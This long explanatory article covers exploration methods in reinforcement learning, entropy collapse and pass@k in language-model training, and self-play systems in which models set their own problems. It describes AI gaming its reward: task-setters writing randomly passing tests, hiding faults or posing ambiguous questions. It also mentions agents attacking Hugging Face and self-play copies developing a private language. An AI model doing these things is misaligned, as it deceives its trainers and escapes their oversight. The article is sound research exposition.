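**Thompson sampling.** William Thompson proposed this method in 1933. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each option's average payout. On each turn, it draws one value from each distribution and takes the option with the highest draw. Suppose the agent knows that the steady option pays 0.5 and initially considers every success rate for the risky option equally likely. After the risky option fails once, the probability density of its success rate p is 2(1 − p). There is then a 25% chance that p exceeds 0.5, so the agent tries the risky option again with that probability. The method assumes that the agent's starting beliefs are reasonable and that it can update them correctly. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) notes that exact updating is usually impractical in large problems.

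**Novelty bonuses.** An agent can also add a bonus i to the reward e from the environment, so that it learns from e + i. A common bonus is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited a situation. This bonus falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.1 on the hundredth. Because the bonus becomes part of the agent's value estimates, it can draw the agent towards unfamiliar places many steps away. Using novelty as a proxy for information assumes that unfamiliar situations are worth seeing. The bonus does not change the performance standard.

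Simple counting fails when an agent almost never sees exactly the same screen twice. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) replaced the count with a "pseudo-count". A model assigns the screen a probability ρ, trains on it once, and then assigns it a new probability ρ′. The pseudo-count is:

n = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If the model only records frequencies and a screen has appeared twice in ten observations, ρ is 2/10, ρ′ is 3/11, and the formula returns 2. A model that generalises across similar screens can give a sensible count even for a screen that has never appeared.

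### Rewards that ordinary play rarely finds

The standard test of these bonuses was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with few rewards and many ways to die. To leave the first room, the player has to climb ladders, dodge a creature, fetch a key and go back to open a door. After 50 million frames, the agent with the pseudo-count bonus had reached 15 rooms, while one without it had reached two.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) used a different bonus. One neural network has fixed random weights, and a second network learns to reproduce its output on the screens the agent has seen. The bonus is the second network's error, which is larger on unfamiliar screens. An agent with this bonus averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without it and 4,753 for an average human player. Agents that received only the bonus,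 and no points from the game, still found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms.

The bonus did not help the agent plan far ahead. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key opens one door. The last two doors lead to the room that ends the level, so the player has to save two keys by leaving easier doors shut. Opening those easier doors earns points immediately, and the bonus for saving the keys was too small to make up for the lost points. In another game, Pitfall!, neither agent found any positive reward.

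### Curiosity and the noisy TV

Many curiosity bonuses reward an agent for failing to predict what it will see next. The prediction error normally shrinks as the agent learns, but it never disappears if the outcome is random. For example, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) defines such a bonus as −ln p, where p is the probability the agent's model gave to what happened. Even a perfect model gives each side of a fair coin a probability of 0.5, so the agent keeps earning about 0.69 per toss.

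The usual illustration is a television showing random pictures. The researchers tested this in a virtual maze of nine rooms with a reward only in the farthest room. An agent without curiosity never found the reward, while a curious agent usually learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and an action that changed the channel at random, the curious agents learned drastically more slowly, although some still learned to reach the reward after long training.

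The same problem appeared in Montezuma's Revenge without any television. To stop agents memorising sequences of moves, the test software sometimes repeats the agent's previous action at random. Burda and colleagues found that an agent rewarded for prediction errors went back and forth between two rooms, because it could never predict whether one more step would take it across the boundary. It averaged 400 points, while the agent with no bonus averaged 2,497.

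Researchers have known about this weakness since the early 1990s. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the first proposed remedy was to reward a fall in the prediction error instead of the error itself. The agent then earns nothing for watching a coin once its predictions stop improving, but measuring such improvements in large networks takes a lot of computation. The random-network bonus doesn't require predicting random events, since the network only has to reproduce a fixed function of the current screen. The bonus would fade for a television that switched between a few familiar pictures. But *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) points out that a television with an endless supply of new pictures could still keep the agent watching forever.

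*BAMDP Shaping* describes watching the television as reward hacking of the curiosity bonus. Its remedy uses the potentials from the section on the critic. If the prediction error is used as a potential, the agent gains a bonus when it turns towards the television and loses it when it turns away, so it can no longer collect endless reward by watching.

Others have tried to make counting practical. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) assigns a random +1 or −1 to each visit and trains a network to predict the average for each situation. The average of n such numbers has an expected square of 1/n, so the count can be estimated from the square of the network's output. The paper reports strong results on Montezuma's Revenge but says that count-based methods are still not the usual choice in practice.

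### Losing the way back

An agent can find a promising place and then fail to return to it. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020; published in *Nature* in 2021) divides this failure into "detachment" and "derailment". In detachment, the agent loses track of the place. For example, an agent might explore half of a corridor on its left, use up the novelty bonus there, and then turn to a corridor on its right. The explored half of the left corridor no longer earns a bonus, so the agent has little reason to walk back through it to the unexplored half.

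In derailment, the agent heads for the right place, but its own exploratory actions keep it from arriving. If the route takes 100 precise steps and the agent has a 5% chance of acting at random at each one, its chance of completing the route without a random action is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

The Go-Explore program keeps an archive of the places it has reached and how it reached them. It picks a place, returns there without exploring on the way, and then takes random actions. It adds any new places to the archive and repeats the process. The routes it finds may fail if anything changes, so the program then uses them as demonstrations to train a policy that works despite randomness.

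On Montezuma's Revenge, these policies averaged 43,791 points, compared with 11,618 for the best previous method. When the researchers also had the program track the room, the player's position, the level and the keys, the average rose to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. On Pitfall!, the version without this extra information averaged 6,954, slightly above the human average of 6,463. Another program reached human level on every Atari game at about the same time, though under easier conditions with little randomness.

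Ecoffet and colleagues also simulated a robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf and earned a reward only for doing so. A standard algorithm, PPO, found no reward in a billion frames. An agent with a count-based bonus also found none, and never learned to grasp the object reliably. Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves, and the policies trained from them succeeded in 99% of trials.

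In these experiments, Go-Explore returned to a place by restoring a saved state of the simulator, which a robot in a real kitchen can't do. The paper also describes a version that uses a learned policy to travel back, but this takes more work and the policy can fail on the way.

### Experiments that do harm

An agent that learns by trial and error may cause damage before it learns which actions to avoid. In the textbook's taxi example, the problem generator suggests trying the brakes on different road surfaces. If the taxi tests them by braking hard at full speed on ice, the critic can accurately report a crash only after it happens. UCB would select this test because it gives every untried action an infinite score.

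Avoiding the test isn't safe either, because the taxi may then meet ice for the first time with a passenger on board. A better plan is to brake at low speed on a closed track. A car travelling at speed v with constant deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/(2a). If the ice allows a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the taxi stops in 12.5 metres from 5 metres per second. It can then calculate that it would need 112.5 metres from 15 metres per second, without testing at that speed. This calculation depends on the ice behaving in much the same way at both speeds. The taxi also has to know beforehand that braking on ice is risky, and its designers may have to build in that knowledge.

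Novelty bonuses can make the problem worse. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their agent had collected the rewards it knew how to get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They suspect these situations stayed novel because surviving in them is difficult. They had also let bonuses continue after a game ended, so that the risk of losing future bonuses would not make the agent too cautious. This improved exploration, and it did no harm because the game restarts when the character dies.

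Designers can train an agent in simulation, start it from human demonstrations, or block some actions. But a simulator may model ice incorrectly, demonstrations may not cover it, and the list of blocked actions may be incomplete. Isolation can fail too. If METR is right about why agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they did the damage in search of information.

### Loss of variety in language models

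A language model in reinforcement learning explores by sampling different answers. Researchers measure how varied its choices are by their entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over the possible next tokens, each with probability p. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If one has a 97% probability and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is about 0.17. When the entropy is close to zero, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so there are few alternatives to compare.

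Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy fell sharply early in training unless they intervened. A June 2025 blog summary of the paper gives the scale of the fall. The study covered eleven models, and after about a twelfth of the training, entropy had dropped by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gains. Cui and colleagues fitted performance R to entropy with this formula:

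R = −a·eᴴ + b

Performance rises as entropy falls, but it can't exceed b − a, its value when entropy reaches zero. For example, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, a model with an entropy of 1 scores about 33% and can reach at most 50%. If the formula holds, more training of the same kind soon stops helping.

Entropy falls because training mostly rewards choices that the model already favours, and making these more likely makes its output less varied. Making a rare choice more likely has the opposite effect. Cui and colleagues therefore limited the updates for the tokens that contributed most to the fall. Their Clip-Cov method restricts those updates directly, and their KL-Cov method penalises them. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the team's summary in the documentation of a training library, reports that KL-Cov raised the average score on seven mathematics tests from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter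 model, and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter one. It reports gains from both methods on every test, but its figures show that Clip-Cov lowered the score on the AMC test for both models.

Some of the fall comes from the learning element. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that PPO's limits on each update shift the entropy, and that adjusting them can prevent the collapse. Low entropy matters for more than exploration, since *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models with a more severe collapse were also worse at estimating how likely they were to be right.

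*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) found that keeping entropy high is not enough. It compared several training methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the methods that kept the most entropy did not consistently score best. One method drove entropy almost to zero early on, but its 7-billion-parameter model solved 71.0% of the problems in MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The score of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and almost none included a final answer in the required format. Because nearly every attempt then failed, the model had few differences in score to learn from, and it never recovered.

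*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from such training, recommends Clip-Cov but says it does not prevent every collapse. In one run without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed high but accuracy repeatedly rose and fell, so the model kept trying different things without steadily improving.

### Whether training finds new solutions

Loss of variety raises the question of whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model's pass@1 can rise while its pass@k for larger k falls, as this invented example with two problems shows.

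| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 2% | 21% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0.05% | 45% | 56% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original "base" models overtook them as attempts increased. In one run, the score for a single attempt on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

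To check whether lucky guesses explained this result, the researchers read the reasoning by hand. In one set, the base model reached the right answer to 25 of the hardest solvable problems, and for 24 of these it produced at least one sound argument. The trained model's typical answers were also already likely under the base model. The entropy lost in training explained only part of the difference in coverage. When the researchers made the trained model's sampling as varied as the base model's, its coverage improved slightly but remained lower.

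How much this matters depends on the goal of training. A person who needs one good answer benefits greatly if a solution that used to appear once in a thousand attempts now appears half the time, even though pass@1,000 may hardly change. But if developers hope that a model will keep improving through its own practice, coverage is important because the method can only reinforce solutions the model produces. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, the chance of at least one success is 0.8% with eight attempts and about 3% with 32. Yue and colleagues found that going from 8 to 32 attempts improved coverage slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one.

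Several replies were more optimistic. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) notes that some studies, such as ProRL (2025), have expanded what a model can solve by training it for longer and with more careful control. Other studies found more benefit from judging the reasoning as well as the final answer.

Cai and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each problem to find those that the model rarely or never solved. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of these problems, then continued with ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points.

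This result supports Yue and colleagues' finding about ordinary training and fits their observation that a model can gain new solutions by learning from a stronger one. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning would have found those solutions without the teacher. Two of the three tests also had only 30 problems each, so solving one more problem raises a model's score on either by over three points.

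The largest models in these two studies had 32 and 8 billion parameters, and both used problems with short, checkable answers. Yue and colleagues suggested that better exploration, more training, or tasks with many rounds of interaction might produce solutions that the base model lacks. The leading systems of 2026 train at a much larger scale, often on tasks with many rounds, so these results don't establish what reinforcement learning adds to them.

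## Systems that set their own training problems

A problem generator can choose whole tasks as well as actions within a task. It may pick tasks from a collection or write new ones. People have done this job for most learning systems, but in 2025 and 2026 several research groups trained language models to set problems for themselves.

### Instance selectors and near misses

The instance selector in *Models of Learning Systems* can be a person or part of the program. In psychological experiments on concept learning, the experimenter picks every example. At the other extreme, a program by Popplestone generated its own examples while learning to recognise winning positions in tic-tac-toe. It formed competing hypotheses about what makes a position a win and produced positions that would distinguish between them, but an outside critic still had to judge each position.

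The article calls a selector sophisticated only if it chooses examples to improve what the performance element currently does badly. Designers can make this easier by letting the other parts inspect how the performance element reaches its decisions. By this test, an experiment generator in Mitchell's checkers design would be sophisticated if it looked for positions that the formula evaluates inaccurately, but not if it always used the normal opening board.

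Winston's program for learning block structures shows how much a well-chosen example can teach. It was given examples of an arch, which were two posts with a lintel across them, and "near misses", which lacked only a few essential properties of an arch, such as two posts with a fallen lintel. If a figure lacks just one property, the program can infer that arches need it. If a figure lacks five, any one or more of them might disqualify it, which leaves 31 possibilities.

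### Why difficulty matters

In training like that of the mathematics example in the first section, a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts get the same score. With eight independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of this is:

p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

At a success rate of either 95% or 5%, the chance is about 66%, so roughly two problems in three are wasted. At 50%, the chance is only 0.8%.

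The success rate rises as the model learns, so a problem that was once useful can become too easy. A task-setter can then write harder ones. But a problem that the model solves half the time isn't necessarily useful. A model guessing coin tosses also succeeds half the time, and practice won't improve its guesses.

### Regret as a reward for the task-setter

A task-setter that learns needs a reward of its own. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) compared several ways of generating mazes for an agent to practise in. Placing the walls at random rarely produced anything like a real maze. Rewarding the task-setter for lowering the agent's score encouraged it to wall off the goal completely.

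Their own method, PAIRED, adds a second agent that plays the same mazes. The task-setter's reward is an estimate of regret, the shortfall from the best possible result:

regret = second agent's reward − first agent's reward

Suppose an agent scores 0 for failing and up to 1 for reaching the goal, with more for arriving sooner. Both agents score 0 in an impossible maze and might both score 0.9 in an easy one, so the regret is 0 in either case. If only the second agent succeeds, the regret might be 0.8 in a short maze and 0.5 in a long one. The task-setter therefore gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the first agent still fails.

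Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents in difficult mazes that people had designed. In one called Labyrinth, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 40% of 50 trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against a task-setter built to lower their scores and 0% for agents trained in random mazes. In another maze, the success rates were 18%, 0% and 0%. But the method depends on the second agent's ability, because a solvable maze that neither agent can solve has an estimated regret of 0, the same as an impossible maze.

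### Absolute Zero and R-Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a single language model write programming problems and solve them. Each problem has a program, an input and an output. The solver sees part of the problem and has to predict the output, find an input that gives the stated output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. Python runs each program to get the correct output, so the model doesn't have to supply it. The software also rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs when run twice.

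If s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the task-setter's reward is:

r = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

With eight attempts, the average reward for a task with success rate p is 1 − p − (1 − p)⁸. The table compares this with the chance that the solver learns nothing.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance that all eight attempts score the same | Task-setter's average reward |
|---|---|---|
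| 1% | 92% | 0.07 |
| 5% | 66% | 0.29 |
| 26% | 9% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.50 |
| 80% | 17% | 0.20 |
| 95% | 66% | 0.05 |

Training raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier model in the comparison, which had been trained on 57,000 curated problems, scored 48.6. The Qwen model's mathematics average rose by 15.2 points, although the training used only code. Llama 3.1 8B improved much less, from 16.0 to 19.2, and reached 20.5 when trained on curated problems instead. Some of the public test problems may also have been in the Qwen models' earlier training data, which would make their gains harder to interpret.

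Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, applied the idea to mathematics questions in ordinary language, without any program to check the answers. The task-setter and the solver start as copies of the same model and train in turn. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer serves as the correct one. If a is the share of answers that agree with it, the task-setter's reward is:

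r = 1 − 2|a − ½|

The task-setter's reward is 1 when five of the solver's ten answers agree, 0.6 when seven do, and 0 when all ten do. The task-setter also loses reward for questions worded like others in the same batch. If a quarter of the batch are near-copies, the reward for each of them falls by 0.25. The solver trains only on questions where three to seven of its answers agree.

The table shows average scores on mathematics tests, with 15 training steps in each round.

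| Model size | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Most of the gain came in the first round, and larger models took longer to decline. On the project page for *R-Zero*, the 4-billion-parameter model's average across mathematics and other tests barely changed after the first round, going from 34.3 to 34.9 and then 34.6. In the first round, training the task-setter raised that model's mathematics average by 3.7 points compared with using an untrained task-setter, and raised an 8-billion-parameter model's by 1.5 points.

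Filtering questions by difficulty also mattered. Without the filter, the 4-billion-parameter model's average on general reasoning tests fell from 31.2 to 26.7, just above its score of 26.3 before training. Huang and colleagues think the filter also removes ambiguous questions, because they tend to produce many different answers.

### Planting bugs in real software

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to both set and solve tasks in existing software projects. As task-setter, the model damages a project's code and removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. As solver, it is given the missing tests and has to repair the code so that they pass.

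Software checks each bug before the solver sees it. Enough tests must pass on the original code and fail on the damaged code. The software also restores the damaged files one at a time, and rejects the bug unless each restoration makes at least one failing test pass. It then deletes the project's version history, which might contain the original code, before the solver starts.

The task-setter gets −1 for a bug that fails these checks and −0.8 for one that the solver always or never fixes. Otherwise it gets 1 − 1.8s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. For valid bugs, this is Absolute Zero's reward multiplied by 1.8 and lowered by 0.8. With eight attempts, the average reward therefore also peaks at a success rate of about 26% (Wei and colleagues say around 20%).

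Training raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it scored higher than a model that practised on the same projects with problem descriptions and tests from people. Both benchmarks contain many faulty tasks, and the measurements on SWE-bench Verified have a standard error of about two points, so a small lead at any one moment would be weak evidence that it was better. More impressively, the model learned to fix problems described in ordinary language after practising only on problems specified by tests.

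The reward for difficulty contributed almost nothing. A task-setter rewarded only for validity, with 1 for a valid bug and −1 for an invalid one, did nearly as well. Wei and colleagues suspect that the solve rate was too noisy to learn from. If the true solve rate is 25%, the rate measured over eight attempts has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points.

The instructions for creating bugs made more difference. When simply asked for bugs, the model tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the solver learned least. Telling the model to remove large pieces of code worked better, and mixing this with instructions to undo past changes to the project worked best. People therefore did part of the task-setter's job by writing its instructions. But the model still had to keep writing new bugs, because a solver trained on bugs saved from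 earlier runs did worse.

### Rewards for tasks that teach nothing

A task-setter's reward is a proxy for how much the solver learns, so the task-setter can exploit it. Wei and colleagues describe how a sufficiently capable task-setter could do this by writing a test that passes at random about a quarter of the time. The task-setter would get close to its highest average reward, and nothing the solver did would affect whether the test passed.

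Requiring the test to give the same result every time wouldn't solve the problem. The test could calculate a number from the text of the solver's code and pass only code that produced certain numbers. The same code would always get the same result, but different repairs would pass or fail as if by chance. The task-setter could add an exception so that the original code always passed. If it couldn't change the tests, it could hide a random fault in the program and make the codebase too confusing for the solver to find the fault. Wei and colleagues think such tricks are hard to rule out in theory for a task-setter that can write any code, though a model that doesn't understand its training set-up may never come up with them.

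R-Zero's reward has a similar weakness with ambiguous questions. Suppose the task-setter generates the question "How many whole numbers are there between 1 and 10?" The answer is 8 without the endpoints and 10 with them. If the solver gives each answer five times, the question earns the full reward and passes the filter, although the solver may have made no arithmetic mistakes.

Some evidence suggests that task-setters exploit their rewards in practice. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites a study from the same year that attributes the plateau in long self-play runs to this. The solver's uncertainty can also be a poor guide to whether a task teaches the intended skill. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) points out that a model may be unsure about a question about an image even when answering it doesn't require the tools the researchers want it to learn to use.

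*Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes SPADE, a system that again uses regret, measured as how much better the solver does with a hint than without one. This should help against tests that pass at random, since a hint can't improve the odds of passing. Ambiguous questions could still score well, because a hint might reveal which answer the task-setter had in mind.

### Tasks that grow alike

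A task-setter can also keep its reward high with a single kind of task. Wei and colleagues give the example of long multiplication, where the task-setter only has to add digits as the solver improves. The task-setter could also chain easy tasks together and require the solver to get them all right. If the solver succeeds at each task 90% of the time, it completes a chain of 13 about 25% of the time. When the solver improves to 95%, the task-setter can restore that rate with a chain of 27. The difficulty stays near the level that earns the most reward, but the solver practises nothing new.

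A Stanford student project, *CS224R Final Report*, reports a collapse of this kind in number puzzles. Its task-setter ended up generating puzzles at a single, hard difficulty, and the solver's average accuracy was 40.5%, compared with 59.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning without a task-setter. A stronger bonus for variety raised accuracy to about 51%, the same as generating the puzzles uniformly at random. Also drawing half of each batch from curated data raised it to 58.3%, about the same as ordinary reinforcement learning. No version could solve puzzles with more numbers than the training puzzles had.

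Removing R-Zero's penalty for repetition lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics average from 49.1 to 45.8. But *R-Diverse* (2026) identifies two kinds of repetition that the penalty misses. The penalty compares questions only within a batch, so the task-setter can return to the same themes in later rounds. It also compares wording, so it may miss questions that need the same reasoning. For example, a question about a train covering 60 kilometres an hour for three hours shares little wording with one about a tap filling a tank at 60 litres an hour for three hours, but both require multiplying a rate by a time. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) also found that the questions stopped developing early in training, and that standard measures of diversity failed to detect this.

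According to *Tool-R0* (2026), a model given only general instructions to write diverse tasks keeps producing a few likely patterns. Tool-R0 instead draws a random specification for each task, which sets the subject, the type of conversation, the number of tools available and the number of tool calls in the answer. The model then writes a task that fits the specification. People set the probabilities for the draw, so the variety comes partly from them.

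These problems are harder to detect in open-ended work such as creative writing. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that task-setters in such work tend to choose familiar tasks and neglect rare, demanding ones, such as those involving subtle metaphors. Open-ended work also has no success rate to measure, so tasks can swing between trivial and too difficult.

### Answer keys that get worse

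In R-Zero, the answer key becomes less reliable as the questions get harder. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that 79% of the majority answers were correct in the first round and that the share then fell. Even at the start, the solver earned rewards for wrong answers on about one question in five. These mistaken rewards may contribute to the decline in later rounds, as may repetitive tasks.

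The filter adds to the difficulty. The solver has nothing to learn from a question when all ten answers agree. It can learn more when only three to seven agree, but the majority answer, which serves as the answer key, is then more likely to be wrong.

*Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for questions on which several versions of the solver disagree. This may help to find useful questions, but the answer key still comes from a majority vote. For questions that a program can settle, Absolute Zero runs code instead of relying on a vote. Running a valid program gives the correct output however hard the solver finds it to predict.

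For other subjects, researchers have tried giving the task-setter information that the solver lacks. SPICE, a 2025 system, writes questions and reference answers from documents. Wei and colleagues report that it improved general reasoning more than methods without outside material. *Learning What to Practice* describes DARC, a variation in which the teacher has the same weights as the student but also sees the source documents. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses an outside search system. These sources can fill gaps in the model's knowledge, but the documents may contain errors, and the model may misread them when it writes the answer key.

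### One model in every role

The least protected arrangement uses copies of one model as task-setter, solver and judge. Suppose the model counts 1 as a prime. The task-setter sets the problem of finding how many primes are below 10, the solver usually answers five, and the judge accepts that answer. The correct answer is four, but nothing in the system would reveal the mistake. KataGo's blind spot for ring-shaped groups may have survived practice against itself for a similar reason.

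Training the roles separately can make their errors diverge, but it may not correct the errors they started with. *J-Zero* (2026) develops a task-setter, a solver and a judge together without any starting data, so its designers also have to check the quality of the judge. Training can also collapse, as when a model rewarded for agreeing with itself learned to give every problem the same answer.

### Drift away from real use

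Even valid, varied tasks with correct answers may prepare a model for the wrong work. Wei and colleagues point out that someone who practised only with a Python interpreter could learn every detail of the language but little of the knowledge contained in real software projects. This is one reason their system plants bugs in real projects. It also turns the solver's failed repairs into new problems, which resemble developers' mistakes more closely than bugs made by deleting large amounts of code.

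They are particularly doubtful about using self-play to improve how models communicate with people. Two copies of a model could develop an efficient private language that nobody else understands. The Ultimatum game shows a related problem with cooperation. One player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. A purely self-interested player should accept any positive offer, but people often reject offers they consider unfair. An agent that had practised only against self-interested copies of itself might offer a person 1% and end up with nothing.

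More self-play should make a Go or chess system stronger, given enough computing power and a large enough model. But Wei and colleagues recommend limiting self-play when a model sets its own tasks, because the task-setter's best strategy may teach the solver nothing. They also advise basing tasks on large, varied collections of real code or documents and keeping the task-setter close to its original instructions.

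## Working out which part failed

When a system that sets its own problems stops improving, its task-setter may be repeating itself, its answer key may be full of mistakes, or its solver may have stopped learning. A graph of test scores can look much the same in all three cases. To find the faulty part, engineers have to look at what the agent tried, how the critic scored it, and what changed afterwards. They can check the parts in this order:

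1. Score a sample of the agent's behaviour by a standard that the critic doesn't use, such as an expert's judgement of the full record. If the critic's scores are high and the independent ones are low, suspect the critic. Suspect it too if it gives low scores to work that the expert considers good.
2. If both scores are low, search the training records for better behaviour. If the agent never tried any, suspect the problem generator.
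3. If the agent tried it and the critic scored it well, check whether it became more likely. If it didn't, suspect the learning element.
4. If the agent learned the better behaviour but fails in use, suspect the performance element or a change in conditions.

If the performance element can't represent the better behaviour, the agent will never try it or never learn it, so engineers can misread the second or third check. They can rule this out by training the performance element directly on examples of good behaviour, much as Schmied and colleagues did with recorded button games.

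### A taxi that brakes too late

Suppose an automated taxi often stops past the line at pedestrian crossings when it rains. Its critic scores each stop from 0 to 1, based on where the taxi stopped and how sharply it braked. The engineers ask a driving examiner to judge recordings of 200 stops in the rain without seeing the critic's scores. The examiner passes six. The critic gave those six about 0.9 and the others about 0.4, so its scores match the examiner's judgments and it is probably working correctly.

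The engineers then search the records of 5,000 wet stops from training. The taxi usually began braking 20 metres before the line, but in 150 cases it began at 35 metres and stopped well. It had therefore tried the better behaviour, and the critic had given those stops about 0.9 too. But early braking made up 3% of wet stops at both the start and the end of training.

This points to the learning element, unless the performance element can't represent different braking distances for wet and dry roads. To check, the engineers train a copy of the performance element on good stops of both kinds, and the copy learns to brake at 35 metres in the rain and 20 metres in dry weather.

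In the learning element's code, the engineers find a filter meant to remove sensor errors by discarding any score more than 0.4 away from the recent average for the same weather. The average for wet stops is 0.97 × 0.4 + 0.03 × 0.9, or about 0.42. A good stop scores 0.48 above that, so the filter has been discarding every good wet stop and keeping the bad ones. It does no harm in dry weather, where most stops score about 0.9. After the engineers remove the filter and retrain the taxi, it brakes early in 95% of wet stops. This result is better evidence for the diagnosis than the process of elimination that led to it.

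Back on the road, the taxi stops well in the rain but still overshoots in the half hour afterwards. It detects wet roads with a windscreen rain sensor, which reads "dry" as soon as the rain stops. All its wet stops in training took place during rain. When the engineers replay the failed stops with the correct road condition supplied, the taxi brakes early. It has learned to brake early on wet roads, but its performance element lacks the information that the road is still wet.

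### Faults that hide other faults

The taxi had the sensor problem from the beginning, but nobody could notice it while the taxi braked late on every wet road. Dietterich and Buchanan pointed out in 1981 that one fault can hide another in this way.

Two faults can also hide each other. Suppose the taxi had never tried early braking, and the filter would have discarded the good scores anyway. Repairing either fault alone would change nothing, so engineers who tested one repair at a time would wrongly conclude that both parts worked. If they had one possible repair for each of the four parts, testing every combination would take 2⁴ = 16 training runs.

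Dietterich and Buchanan also noted that engineers can't change some parts without changing others. In Mitchell's checkers program, for example, the performance element and the critic share a formula, so replacing the formula changes both. In most reinforcement learning, a new learning element produces a different policy, which gathers different experience. Engineers can avoid this by training the old and new learning elements on the same saved records, but the result may not hold when each gathers its own.

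### Who is to blame for CoinRun

Even with one fault and full records, the checks may not show which part to repair. During training, the CoinRun agent reached coins, earned the correct reward and became better at reaching them. It ran past them only after researchers moved them away from the right-hand end of the level. The checks correctly trace the failure to this change in conditions, but the designers could still blame any of three parts.

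In the training levels, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level led to the same behaviour, so the critic's rewards fit both goals. No critic that scored only behaviour could have separated them, and Langosco and colleagues treat the reward as correct. The case against the critic is stronger in their maze with the yellow line, because a reward for reaching yellow lines doesn't settle whether colour or shape matters. They count the agent's later preference for a yellow gem as a failure only if the designers meant the agent to collect lines.

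The problem generator never supplied a level that separated the two goals. This explanation has the best practical support, because moving the coin in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. To supply such levels, however, the designers have to know which features to separate. In CoinRun the coin was also always beside a tall wall, so the agent could still have learned to head for walls if the levels had moved the coin and the wall together.

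Two goals fitted the learning element's data, and it learned the wrong one. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization depends mostly on the learner's built-in preferences, or inductive biases, because misleading proxies are common in any complex environment. A proxy may be easier to learn because it relies on simpler features or provides more frequent feedback. They give the example of human evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible. It is hard to blame the learning element, though, because its preference was wrong only for these designers. If they had wanted an agent that runs right and had used the coin to mark the finish, a learner that preferred coins would have failed them.

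For CoinRun, the problem generator is the most useful part to blame, because fixing it takes little effort and is known to work. When designers don't know which features coincide in training, they can't create new levels that target the problem, and the learner's built-in biases matter more.

### Outer and inner alignment

Researchers who study how to make AI systems do what people intend often divide failures into two kinds instead of four. Outer alignment fails when the training objective is wrong, and inner alignment fails when the trained system doesn't pursue the training objective. CoinRun looks like a failure of inner alignment, because the reward for coins was right but the agent pursued something else.

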